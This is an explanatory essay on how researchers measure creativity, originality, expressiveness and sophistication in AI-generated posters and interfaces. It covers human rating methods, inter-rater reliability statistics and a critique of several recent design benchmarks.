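# Measuring creativity, originality and expressiveness in machine-generated design

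## What do creativity, originality, expressiveness and sophistication mean in design?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or code from a written request. People now use them to make posters, advertisements, product images and working interfaces. Researchers who study creativity in these designs want to know whether they are original and expressive as well as correct and well finished. They collect ratings from people, calculate how much the designs differ from one another, and use language models that can read images to judge them. Most of the researchers' vocabulary comes from the psychology and philosophy of creativity. It was developed to describe human makers and doesn't always fit machines.

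The two kinds of generator that matter most are text-to-image models and language models that write code. A text-to-image model takes a written description and returns a picture. The dominant type, according to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A language model can design by writing the HTML of a web page, which a browser turns into a screen. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models this way on 160 briefs each. A brief is the written task given to a designer or a model. Unlike a picture, which is a flat grid of pixels, an interface has buttons and tables that a tester can check one at a time.

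Suppose a town swimming pool is opening late on Fridays and needs a printed poster that gives the hours, price and address. One possible design shows a swimmer under a full moon, in deep blues, with a clean headline and all the required details. Another shows a grid of boiled eggs on a violet background, with no hours or address. A third is black except for a small pale blue rectangle, the pool seen from above, with the hours, price and address inside it. From across the road, the rectangle looks like the only lit window on a dark street.

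The moonlit swimmer and the lit window would pass a checklist, but the eggs would fail. All three might pass a test of polish that checks for sharp edges, even spacing and legible type. Neither test distinguishes the moonlit swimmer, which most viewers have seen many times, from the lit window.

Checklists have also largely stopped distinguishing machine designs from human ones. Rusia and colleagues wrote yes/no criteria for every brief, covering the type of screen, the content it must show and the controls it needs. Every model met more than 90% of them. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met 99.2%, while human designers' work met 98.0%. Better performance on a task doesn't bring more novelty either. *CreativeBench* (2026) compared models of different sizes from one family on programming, where a computer can check whether an answer works. The larger models wrote more working programs, but the novelty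 of their solutions levelled off or fell.

### The standard definition, and surprise

Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition" of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out under that name in 2012 and traced it back to the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists several terms for the second requirement, including "useful", "effective", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand". The last is the most practical in design because a brief states the task, so appropriateness means how well a design meets its brief. Originality alone is not enough because, as Immanuel Kant remarked in a line the encyclopedia quotes, "there can be original nonsense".

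Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argues that originality and usefulness should be multiplied to measure creativity. Someone who invents the wheel in the twenty-first century has made something very useful but not original. An aeroplane built of cinderblocks is highly original but cannot fly. Adding the two qualities would make both inventions look extremely creative, while multiplying them gives both a score of zero, which is surely right.

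*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Simonton's theory but averages its scores for usefulness, originality and surprise instead of multiplying them. On question answering, GPT-4o scored 89.0, 9.6 and 8.8 out of 100, for an overall creativity score of 35.8. The model QwQ-32B scored 70.4, 21.8 and 19.7, for an overall score of 37.3. These averages are almost equal, but multiplying the same numbers would give QwQ-32B about four times GPT-4o's score. However, Simonton requires scales with a true zero for multiplication, and a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 7 doesn't have one. It is safer to treat the formula as a reminder that a high score on one quality can't make up for the absence of another than to use it to combine ratings.

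Many writers add a third requirement, surprise, to novelty and value. The philosopher Margaret Boden writes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that creative ideas and artifacts must be "new, surprising, and valuable". Simonton draws much the same list from American patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and nonobvious, and he writes creativity as C = N × U × S, for novelty, utility and surprise. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, give the example of a keyboard with its letters in a new order. It is new and somebody may find it useful, but they don't count it as creative because anyone could have foreseen that letters can be rearranged.

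Much generated design achieves literal novelty easily. A text-to-image model can produce a moonlit swimmer that matches no earlier poster exactly, then produce another a minute later with a different moon and a different stroke. Surprise is a stricter test, but it depends on the viewer. Patent examiners judge obviousness from the standpoint of a person with ordinary skill in the field, and a poster that surprises a passer-by may be familiar to a working designer. Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise: at an unlikely event, at an idea that unexpectedly fits a familiar style, and at an idea that seemed impossible until someone had it. A rating form with a single box for surprise can't distinguish them.

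Philosophers also dispute whether creative work must have value. The encyclopedia reports an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They hold that the device may still be creative, though it is useless even for its own purpose. Measuring value against a brief avoids some of this dispute, because a brilliant advertisement for a fraud can do exactly what its brief asks. But a designer who sees that the brief is wrong and answers a better one then loses marks for appropriateness.

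### New to whom?

Boden distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is still imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison before her. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, because an idea nobody has had before must be new to the person who has it.

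The example works only because the girl hasn't read the play. A teacher can usually find out whether a child has read something. But a model's training data may include much of the recorded history of its field, including earlier versions of the ideas it produces, so it is unclear what could count as new to the model.

Papers differ on what a work must be compared with to count as new. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) counts a text as new to the model if it lies outside the training set. Such a text may also be new to history, since developers commonly train on all the data they can get. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) compares an idea with everything the same maker has produced before. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of machine-learning engineering, judges P-creativity (novelty to the system) against the system's prior knowledge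 and experience, and H-creativity (novelty in history) against documented human solutions.

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) uses P-creativity for a practical reason. Historical newness is nearly impossible to verify outside a few fields such as mathematics, whereas newness to the model can be checked against a record of what the model did earlier. The paper also argues that the distinction between the two is "collapsing", because as models absorb more information, less remains that is new to the model but old to humanity. But what a model usually produces may be far narrower than what it has absorbed. If a model that almost always draws moonlit swimmers one day draws the lit window, the poster is a large departure from its earlier work, even though the training data may hold a dozen like it.

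Yang and Tuzhilin's formula leaves the set of known objects open. It measures H-creativity when that set contains everything in history, and P-creativity when it contains only what one maker knows. On this approach, novelty is how far a design differs from a stated set of other designs, called the reference set, so a novelty score means little unless that set is specified.

Outright copying is the clearest failure of originality, and text-to-image models can do it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* describes models that return near-identical copies of training images when prompted with those images' training captions. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports no credible case of copying among 2,500 generated images per model. Its audit matched each image to its nearest neighbours among 2,500 human-made ones, and the flagged matches shared a style, such as warm Renaissance colour, but not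 a composition. The two findings are compatible, since the audit could catch only copies of images in its comparison set. Passing the audit is also only weak evidence of originality, because a design can be unoriginal without copying any particular poster, as the moonlit swimmer is.

Viewers compare a design with what they happen to have seen. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this B-novelty, "in the eye of the beholder", and suggest that it explains why people often find a model's output creative even when it would not count as creative in theory. Human ratings measure something close to B-novelty. The term "originality" is best used for novelty as people judge it, including whether they think the idea is the maker's own, and "novelty" for the comparison with a reference set. Not all published studies make this distinction, and some use "originality" for a calculated number.

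### Expressiveness and sophistication

Designers use "expressive" in two senses that are easily confused. In the first, an expressive design strongly conveys a theme, a mood or a point of view. The textbook *Language of Graphic Design* introduces expression with a dictionary entry that includes the "depiction of mood or sentiment". In the second, an expressive design departs from convention. The expressive aesthetics scale, a questionnaire dimension for web design, is closer to this sense because it covers creativity, originality and the breaking of design conventions.

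"Expressive" can mean that a design conveys something, such as a feeling, or that it breaks convention, and a design can do one without the other. A funeral notice with a black border, a serif typeface and a single lily conveys grief while following every convention. A bank's website with its menu running diagonally up the page is unconventional but probably conveys nothing. Raters who are asked how expressive a design is, without being told which sense is meant, may give different answers depending on the sense they assume. The first sense is more useful, because originality already covers much of the second.

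*Language of Graphic Design* calls expression completely subjective and says it depends wholly on the designer's own ideas, moods and outlook. This is hard to apply to machines, because a poster can't show whether the model that made it has any of these. Researchers can test the effect on viewers, such as whether people who see the pool poster without its text come away with the idea of night, quiet or an invitation.

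Sophistication has no agreed definition, and none of the definitions of creativity above mentions it. In practice it means the refinement and richness that people perceive in a design. Researchers usually measure it with one questionnaire item, leaving each rater to decide what the word covers. The moonlit swimmer could score very well on sophistication with carefully chosen typefaces and a subtle range of blues, even if the design contained no new ideas.

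### A design, a set of designs and a system

The qualities discussed so far describe a single poster. A person who asks a model for twenty posters also cares whether they differ. Diversity is how much the designs in a set differ from one another, so it can't be judged from a single design. Twenty versions of the lit window might each impress a judge who saw only that one, but a judge who saw all twenty would notice the repetition.

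Diversity also differs from distance from the usual. Twenty moonlit swimmers in different poses and palettes can vary a good deal while all staying close to the cliché. Albalak and colleagues, who work with text, include both ideas in their definitions. A response is creative when it is of high quality and far from a reference set of responses. A system is creative when it reliably produces such responses and they vary among themselves. An evaluation should therefore discard the responses that fail on quality or distance before it measures how much the rest vary. Otherwise, a model could earn a high diversity score with varied responses that are poor or close to the usual.

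Researchers don't always say which level they are scoring. He and colleagues' benchmark uses "originality" for two different measures. On tasks with correct answers, it is the number of distinct groups among a model's correct solutions, which is a property of the set. On storytelling tasks, it is a judge's score of how fresh a single story is. Both measures are reasonable, but comparing them as if they were the same quantity would be a mistake.

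Judging the system that made the designs is different from judging the designs themselves. One striking poster is little evidence of the system's creativity, since the user may have generated two hundred and kept the best. Even a long run of good designs doesn't resolve the philosophical dispute over whether the system is creative. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that judging outputs as novel or useful can't settle this, because a machine may produce a novel object without representing the setting in which it matters or observing what follows from it. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss Berys Gaut's case of a person who knocks over some paints and accidentally produces a beautiful, original picture. Gaut concludes that creativity requires intention. Pearson and colleagues think it requires an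 ability to produce novel, valuable and surprising things, which a machine without conscious intentions could have. Whether the process should affect how a particular design is judged is a separate question, which experiments can address.

### Some terms of measurement

To compare designs by calculation, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its image, so that similar images get similar lists. They then use the distance between two lists as a proxy for the difference between the designs.

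Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they do so perfectly, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

Reliability is how consistently different judges, or the same judges on another occasion, rank the same designs. Validity is whether a score measures the property it is named after. A score can be reliable without being valid. Rusia and colleagues found that ordinary image embeddings change in almost the same way when a layout is rearranged as when its wording or icons are changed. A similarity score built on them would give the same result every time, but it couldn't distinguish a new layout from an old one with new wording or icons.

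## How are people asked to rate creative design?

Suppose the pool's manager has twenty posters for the Friday opening, some made by people and some by models, and wants to know which are the most creative. If the manager asks people to rate them, the ratings will depend on who the raters are and what the form asks. The best-known procedure for collecting such ratings is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982.

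Researchers before Amabile often gave judges a definition of creativity or trained them to agree. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, object that such coaching makes it unclear what the judges' agreement means. Amabile's working definition was that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is, so judges don't need explicit criteria. Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that judges may not know why a product seems creative, so long as they agree that it does.

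### The consensual assessment technique

The researcher first gives every maker the same open-ended task. In Amabile's collage studies, people received cardboard, glue and coloured paper, and had about fifteen minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly".

Next the researcher recruits judges who know the field and have roughly equal experience of it. They don't have to be distinguished makers. Each judge rates the works independently, without training or a definition of creativity. The judges compare the works with one another rather than with the best in the field, because every amateur collage would score near the bottom if compared with a Matisse.

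Each judge sees the works in a different random order. If nobody has used the technique on this kind of task before, the judges also rate technical quality and perhaps aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check whether they use "creative" to mean more than "well made" or "likeable". This matters for generated posters, which can be very well made, as the moonlit swimmer is.

Finally, the researcher calculates how well the judges agree. Hennessey and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.70 or more as acceptable in most cases, where 1 is perfect consistency. The researcher can then average the ratings of each work into a single score.

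*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) prints the instructions given to judges of poems. The judges read every poem twice. On the first reading they sorted the poems into low, medium and high groups, and on the second they gave each poem a number from 1 to 6, with roughly the same number of poems at each level. They didn't have to explain their ratings.

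Researchers disagree about whether agreement among judges makes their ratings valid. Hennessey and colleagues hold that in this method reliability is validity by definition, so a product is highly creative if appropriate judges independently agree that it is. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reply that agreement alone isn't enough and that the judges' expertise makes the ratings valid. People might agree on which foreign films are best without speaking the films' languages, but nobody would use their ratings to measure the films' quality.

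That makes the choice of experts important, but in design it is often unclear who the experts are. Kaufman and Baer ask who should judge the creativity of a car commercial, and their candidates include advertising people, car makers, film-makers and prospective buyers. The same problem arises with a poster for a swimming pool, because a graphic designer knows more posters but potential swimmers know whether this one caught their attention.

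### Can novices replace experts?

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers would like to use students or online workers instead. In the poetry study, ten published poets and 106 college students rated 205 very short science-fiction poems. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.22. The students' combined ratings had a reliability of 0.94, so with enough raters they reflected a shared judgement rather than random answers, but that judgement had little in common with the poets'. Correcting for imperfect reliability, which lowers any correlation, would raise the correlation between the groups only to about 0.24.

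Experts and students agreed much more about short stories. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, again used ten experts and 106 students, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two groups' ratings. They suggest that more people read fiction than poetry, so more novices have some basis for judging it. If that is right, posters and websites may be closer to stories, since nearly everyone sees them daily. The little evidence from design is less encouraging. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Lee, Lee and Youn in which professional floral artists and undergraduates rated the same flower arrangements. Differences between the arrangements accounted for twice as much of the variation in the artists' ratings as in the students', so the students were much less able to tell the arrangements apart.

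Some judges fall between the two groups. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "quasi-experts" for people with some experience but no recognised standing. The quasi-experts who rated the stories were English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity research. Those who rated pictures of mousetraps were first-year engineering students, whom the researchers compared with professional engineers and psychology students. The table gives each group's correlation with the experts.

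| What the judges rated | Novices | Quasi-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, creativity | 0.22 | – |
| Short stories, creativity | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Mousetraps, creativity | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Mousetraps, novelty | near 0 | 0.71 |
| Mousetraps, effectiveness | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The novices could apparently judge whether a mousetrap would work but not whether it was new, which makes sense if judging novelty requires knowing other mousetraps. But there were only five mousetraps, so a different opinion of one could change any of these correlations a good deal. The story results are much firmer, and they show how much small panels can vary. The researchers drew ten novices at random a hundred times, and the correlation with the experts averaged 0.56 but ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. Researchers who recruit ten online workers get only one such group, so they can't know how closely it agrees with experts.

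Training may help non-experts rate more like experts. Dollinger and Shafran, whose study Hennessey and colleagues describe, showed non-experts sixteen drawings with experts' ratings. The non-experts then rated a new set, and their ratings correlated at 0.91 with the experts' on average. This method breaks Amabile's rule against training and still requires experts to rate the examples. The test was also small, with twenty drawings and five trained judges, all with backgrounds in psychology.

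Untrained novices' ratings are still useful. For example, a council that wants people to come swimming has good reason to care what the public finds fresh. But a study that reports these ratings as "creativity" should state whose judgment it measured.

### How many judges are enough?

One judge dislikes blue and another has a weakness for empty space. Averaging several judges dilutes such quirks, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

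R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges, which serves as the reliability of a single judge, n is the number of judges, and R is the reliability of their average rating. If r is 0.3, which is low, five judges give an R of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68, and ten give 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. At least six are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.70. Going from one judge to five raises R by 0.38, but the next five raise it by only 0.13.

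In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) asked language models to turn a starting shape into an original drawing and had twelve online raters judge each result. Agreement between individual raters was only 0.25, but the reliability of the twelve together was 0.80, the value the formula gives for twelve raters. The match is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different statistics.

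The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single judge from that of a group. A reliability of 0.94 from 106 students implies about 0.12 for one student, while 0.83 from ten poets implies about 0.33 for one poet. Ten students would reach only 0.58. A large enough crowd can therefore match a small expert panel for reliability, but adding judges averages out only their individual differences. If the students share a taste that the poets lack, using a thousand students will measure that taste more precisely, not remove it. The formula also treats all disagreement as noise, though some disagreement between experts may reflect real differences in taste.

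### Rubrics and the wording of instructions

With a rubric, raters score a design separately on several defined qualities. In the mousetrap study, for example, "elegance" meant how well made, complete and pleasing to the eye the mousetrap was. Readers can then see why a design scored as it did. The boiled eggs and the moonlit swimmer might both get a 3 for creativity, but separate scores for originality and appropriateness would distinguish them.

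Judges can disagree even when the criteria are defined for them. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), four professors and four senior students scored 72 architectural drawings for clarity, detail and overall visual communication. They had each criterion explained to them beforehand but didn't practise together. The reliability of the eight judges' combined scores was 0.16 in one phase and 0.21 in the other. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single judge's reliability would be about 0.02 or 0.03, barely better than chance. The judges didn't rate creativity, which is presumably harder to agree on than legibility.

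A definition can also change what judges look for. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) defined novelty as how new or unique an image feels compared with everyday life, then asked eleven people to rate the novelty of 45 images. When asked later how they had decided, the participants mentioned familiarity, but also whether the background was plain and whether the image looked "real" or "artificial". Raters using this definition might give the boiled eggs a high score and the lit window a lower one, because the latter shows an ordinary pool from above. They might also rate a generated picture as novel simply because it looks unreal.

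Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender followed Amabile's technique in leaving creativity undefined, but told raters to judge the idea and not the technical skill of the drawing. That is sensible for line drawings made with crude tools. It would work less well for posters, where the idea may depend on the execution. For example, a poster might show a lit window at night as a pale blue rectangle surrounded by black. If the black were a slightly washed-out grey, the rectangle would stop looking like a window at night.

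### Severity, compression and order

Judges who agree about the designs may still use a scale differently. Suppose a severe judge gives the eggs 2, the moonlit swimmer 3 and the lit window 5, while a lenient judge gives them 4, 5 and 7. They agree on the order of the posters and on the gaps between them. If both rate every poster, the difference in severity affects all the posters equally and doesn't bias the comparison. But if the severe judge rates only human posters and the lenient judge only machine ones, the machine posters get a two-point advantage just because their judge is more lenient.

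When a collection is too large for each person to rate in full, researchers give each rater a subset. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) used 1,000 images by artists, non-artists and models to make 250 different sets of 120, each with a balanced share of every category. This was meant to ensure that each image appeared at least thirty times and that no category's ratings depended on a few lenient judges.

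Another remedy is to adjust the scores afterwards. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided the results by the spread of those scores, which makes severe and lenient raters' scores comparable. The adjustment treats a lenient rater the same as one who happened to receive thirty unusually good drawings, so it depends on mixing the batches well.

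The poets gave the poems an average rating of 3.09 and the students 4.47, but this difference is weak evidence that experts are more severe than novices. The researchers suggest that poets have higher standards. However, all the judges were instructed to spread the poems roughly evenly over six levels, which would produce an average near 3.5 whatever their standards. The published table also lists a highest student average of 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6. These problems don't affect the finding that the two groups ranked the poems differently.

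Scale compression is the tendency of scores to bunch together, leaving part of the scale unused. Chhetri and colleagues chose 45 images to cover a scale from 1 to 7 and estimated that fourteen belonged at 6 or 7. Individual raters did use those numbers, but no image averaged that high. The researchers attribute this to cautious raters who had seen no examples of a 7. Averaging also contributes, because an image can average 7 only if every rater gives it 7. The researchers may also have overestimated their most novel images. Compression makes it hard to distinguish an exceptional poster from a good one. Telling judges to use every level evenly prevents it, but would also make them spread twenty nearly identical pictures of moonlit swimmers from 1 to 6.

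Order matters because judges have little to compare the first poster with and may be tired by the two-hundredth. The lit window may also look better straight after several moonlit swimmers. If all the judges saw the posters in the same order, these effects would move their scores up and down together, which would look like agreement about the posters. Hennessey and colleagues therefore ask for a different random order for each judge, which turns the effects into noise that averaging can reduce.

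### Choosing between two designs

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two designs and picks one. Severity and compression no longer matter, because there is no scale to use differently. The drawback is the number of pairs. Twenty posters make 190, so researchers usually show each judge a sample and estimate a strength for every design from the results. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. If two designs have strengths a and b, the probability p that the first one wins is:

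p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Rearranging gives the difference in strength as the natural logarithm of the odds: a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the lit window beats the moonlit swimmer in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the moonlit swimmer also beats the eggs 75% of the time, the lit window is about 2.20 ahead of the eggs, and the model predicts that it will beat them 90% of the time.

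Researchers can test that prediction by showing people the lit window beside the eggs. The prediction may fail if people judge different pairs by different standards, for instance by choosing the more useful design when the eggs are present and the fresher one otherwise. The model also gives only relative strengths. Adding 10 to every strength would not change its predictions, and the top-ranked poster of twenty may still be dull if the others are duller.

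*Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparison to test four ways of choosing ideas for pictures. Its own method uses two small language models, trained on concepts from a collection of artworks, to find concepts that fit together in one picture but rarely occur together across a single artist's work. The other ideas came from GPT-4o, random selection and sixteen art students. The same image generator drew every picture, so the students only chose concepts, and they accepted about 15% of the concepts a machine suggested to them. Each method supplied 160 images. Fifty people made 5,000 comparisons for originality, and another fifty made 5,000 for harmony.

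The instructions for originality included the question "Is the combination of concepts in the image original and interesting?" Raters were also asked whether they had ever seen or imagined such a painting before, and whether the painting or the source of its originality was "interesting or valuable". A strange but dull picture could therefore lose on originality. The scores combine novelty with a kind of value, which brings them closer to the standard definition of creativity. Raters might have chosen differently if they had been asked only whether they had seen or imagined such a painting before.

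On originality, the students' ideas had a strength of 0.055, the sampler's 0.050 and GPT-4o's 0.018. All three did significantly better than random selection, with no significant differences among them. The paper doesn't state the scale, but if it is the usual one in the formula above, the students' ideas would beat GPT-4o's in only about 51% of comparisons. On harmony, the sampler scored 0.147 and the students 0.094. That difference was not significant, but both did significantly better than GPT-4o. The study supports its claim that the sampler performs comparably to art students, but the same could be said of GPT-4o on originality.

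### Comparing scores from separate panels

If one panel gives a set of machine posters an average of 4.6 and another gives a set of human posters 4.1, the machine posters aren't necessarily more creative. The second panel may be stricter. It may also have seen stronger posters, which matters because judges using the consensual assessment technique are told to rate works against the others in the set. The lit window would look highly original among nineteen moonlit swimmers but ordinary among nineteen other lit windows. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe the technique's scores as relative to one sample in a particular time and place. Bradley-Terry strengths have the same limitation, because they depend on which designs the judges compared.

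Researchers can partly link two panels by including some of the same works in both sets, as examiners do with different versions of a test. If the second panel rates ten shared posters half a point lower than the first, adding half a point to its other scores would raise the human average to 4.6 and remove the apparent difference. The correction assumes that the panels differ by the same amount at every point on the scale, and that the shared posters look equally original in both sets. Kaufman and colleagues accept such links as a limited form of comparison but say that full standardisation isn't possible. It is safer to have the same judges rate the human and machine posters in one mixed set, without telling them who made which.

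## Is disagreement between expert raters error or taste?

The consensual assessment technique treats agreement among judges as evidence that a design is creative, and averaging their ratings treats disagreement as error. But two experienced designers may both understand the lit-window poster and still disagree about whether it is good. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that researchers should keep such disagreement and study it. They write in their abstract that professional disagreement in creative fields "reflects genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". Later in the paper they claim only that it is not always noise, which is much easier to defend.

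### The Human Creativity Benchmark

The 28 judges were creative professionals from thirteen countries. They worked in five domains: landing pages (the first web pages visitors reach, often from an advertisement), desktop applications, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Four models competed in each domain. The landing-page models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Qwen 3.5.

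Each domain had briefs for three phases of work, which the researchers based on a survey of fifty creative professionals. The model had to propose a new direction in the ideation phase, develop a direction into a fuller design in the mockup phase, and make specific changes to a nearly finished design in the refinement phase.

For each brief, a judge compared the four designs two at a time, without knowing which model had made them, and wrote down what had influenced the choices. The judge then rated each design from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (how faithfully it followed the brief), usability (how well it would work in its campaign or product) and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looked).

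Despite the benchmark's name, none of the study's three scales measured originality. Contra's *Human Creativity Benchmark*, a web page published before the study, had described a planned scale from "generic/derivative" to "highly original", but the study didn't include it. The moonlit swimmer could score 5 on all three scales. The results therefore can't show whether professionals agree about originality, though originality may have influenced their choices between designs.

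The models' rankings changed from phase to phase. The video model Veo 3.1 won 61% of its comparisons at ideation but 39% at refinement, where judges complained that it added new elements when the brief asked for small edits. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no model led all three phases in any domain, but that depends on how one counts. In brand design, Gemini 3 Pro Image took the largest share of first places in all three phases, although GPT Image 1.5 won more of the individual comparisons at ideation.

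All the judges came from the network of Contra, a marketplace for freelance creative professionals where the researchers work. According to Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data*, the company also offers AI developers professionals' judgments for training models. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that expert taste matters.

The released files also contain less data than the paper reports, with 3,174 paired choices instead of 5,940 and 2,247 written responses instead of 3,675. The paper may have counted each choice twice. The first-place shares in its tables are consistent with 495 completed sets of four designs, which would give the reported 5,940 scale ratings but only 2,970 paired choices, half the reported number.

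### Kendall's W and Krippendorff's alpha

Kendall's W measures how far several judges agree on a ranking. Suppose five judges rank four posters, and the researcher adds up the ranks that each poster receives. If the judges agree completely, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20. If their rankings cancel out, all four totals are close to 12.5. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the widest possible spread:

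W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of designs, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. Totals of 8, 11, 14 and 17 give an S of 45 and a W of 540 / 1,500, or 0.36.

That sounds like more agreement than it is, because five judges ranking at random would produce an average W of 0.2. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is more intuitive. For m judges, it equals (mW − 1) / (m − 1) when there are no ties. The table gives both figures for two of the benchmark's domains, assuming five judges per domain, as the paper describes.

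| Phase | Advertising images, W | Correlation between two judges | Landing pages, W | Correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

Agreement rose steadily on advertising images. On landing pages it fell sharply after ideation and barely recovered.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

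α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked twenty designers to choose one screen from each of the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, all generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time and disagreed 37.6% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.376 / 0.5, or 0.248. For ratings, alpha also accounts for how far apart the scores are.

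Hopkins and colleagues report sixty alphas, one for each model in each domain and phase. They range from −0.134 to 0.770, and 21 of them lie within 0.1 of zero. Only the highest passes 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

The researchers calculated these low alphas separately for each model, so they measure whether judges agreed about which of a model's own designs were better, not about which model was best. If a model's six landing pages are all about equally good, alpha will be near zero even if every judge gives them similar scores. At the ideation phase for landing pages, all four alphas lay between −0.060 and 0.075. Yet in that phase W for landing pages was at its highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons.

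### Checkable faults and personal preference

Hopkins and colleagues argue that judges agree more about faults they can check, such as illegible text, than about matters of taste. They say agreement about advertising images rose because judgments at the refinement stage depended on details such as typography and contrast. Typography accounted for 3% of mentions at ideation and about 34% at refinement. Agreement about landing pages fell, they argue, because all four models produced working pages by refinement, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. A judge of desktop applications described relying on "personal opinion and taste of what looks the best in my eyes".

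The judges could disagree widely. They scored one jewellery advertisement by Flux 2 Pro from 2 to 5 for usability and from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One judge called it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. All the judges gave GPT Image 1.5's response to the same brief the same score for prompt adherence.

The rating scales support the argument less well than the comments do. Hopkins and colleagues state that judges agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal, but their tables don't give W or alpha for either scale. Usability and visual appeal scores were also strongly correlated at refinement (0.818). If both scores mostly reflect one general impression, they can't do much to separate professional standards from taste.

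*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Two groups of five designers ranked the work of four image models on nine criteria, with 80 briefs for each. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Designers agreed more on whether the text in an image was correct (average tau 0.224) than on the quality of its typography (0.119), and more on whether the colours matched the brief (0.144) than on whether they went well together (0.103).

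Different designers judged the checkable and the aesthetic criteria, so one group might have agreed more about everything. That seems unlikely, because the two groups had almost the same tau for overall preference, 0.163 and 0.159. But the checkable criteria didn't always get more agreement. Designers agreed slightly more about mood and tone (0.147) than about whether the colours matched the brief. These results also aren't an entirely independent check on the Human Creativity Benchmark, because these designers also came through Contra and the two papers share two authors.

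### Small panels and similar designs

Low agreement on landing pages could arise even among judges with the same taste. If four pages look much alike and are about equally good, a moment's inattention can change a judge's ranking. The same would probably happen if judges ranked four moonlit swimmers.

Some of the benchmark's figures fit this explanation. Hopkins and colleagues used the Friedman test, which estimates how often differences as large as those observed would arise if the four models were equally good. For landing pages, the probability was below 0.0001 at ideation but 0.37 at mockup and 0.47 at refinement. In the last two phases, the ratings gave no good evidence that any model was better than another. At refinement, every model's average score on every scale was between 3.93 and 4.43.

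But equal averages don't prove the designs were alike. If half the judges love a dark page and dislike a light one, and the other half feel the reverse, the two pages also have equal averages. The Friedman test can't distinguish that situation from four interchangeable pages.

The test results for advertising images are harder to interpret. The Friedman statistic for m judges and n designs equals m(n − 1)W, so if those numbers stay the same, a higher W must give a lower p-value. In the benchmark both rose, with the p-value going from 0.001 at ideation to 0.04 at refinement. The two calculations must have used the ratings in different ways, and the paper doesn't explain how. The rise in W is the clearest result in favour of the researchers' argument, and this discrepancy makes it less secure.

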